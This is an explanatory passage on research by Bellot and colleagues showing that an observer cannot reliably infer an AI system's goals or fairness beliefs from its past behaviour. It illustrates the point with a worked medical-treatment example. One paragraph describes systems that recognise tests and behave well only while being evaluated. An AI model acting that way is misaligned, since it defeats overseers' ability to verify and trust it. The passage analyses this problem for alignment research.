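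In the paper's example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the records, 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure, and among these A worked for half and B worked for all. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The records don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure was healthy. The system's predictions for them could therefore be anything, and B may not be the better choice overall, despite its results among the 40%.

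| | Lowest success rate it could expect | Highest success rate it could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 40% | 100% |

The system might therefore rate B 80 percentage points better than A or 40 points worse. Even with an error-free record, the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

The range would be narrower if the new situation were more like the old one. Let h be the share of patients who already had healthy blood pressure, whichever treatment they received. Bellot and colleagues' theorem implies that the observer can rule out the worse treatment exactly when the difference in success rates among those patients is greater than (1 − h)/h. When h is 0.4, the difference must exceed 150 percentage points, which is impossible. When h is 0.9, it must exceed only 11 points, so B's 50-point lead would be enough. Observing the system in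 several environments also helps. But if the system knows that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, no record of past behaviour can rule out any choice.

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour can show that a machine considers its own decisions fair. They call a decision fair if the machine believes the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Suppose 70% of the patients in one group recover. The machine could believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of them would have recovered as members of the other group, and it would behave the same way. An observer can therefore never establish from behaviour alone whether the machine thinks it is being fair.

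These limits apply to a machine that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems that can respond to signs of a test. Passing a finite test shows only that such a system behaves well under that test, and it may behave very differently elsewhere. This is a particular problem for the two-query exam because its environment, in which every situation offers a gamble between the best and worst possible futures, would be easy to recognise as artificial.

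The most important assumption for value verification is that the observer can see what the machine is maximising, because the exam was supposed to find that out. Bellot and colleagues consider what happens if the medical system has learned its own definition of recovery, which counts at least 90% of real recoveries as recoveries. The system could then rate B anywhere from 82 points better than A to 64 points worse. If the observer doesn't know how the system's definition relates to real recovery, the range runs from 100 points better to 100 points worse, and the record gives no information about which treatment the system will choose.
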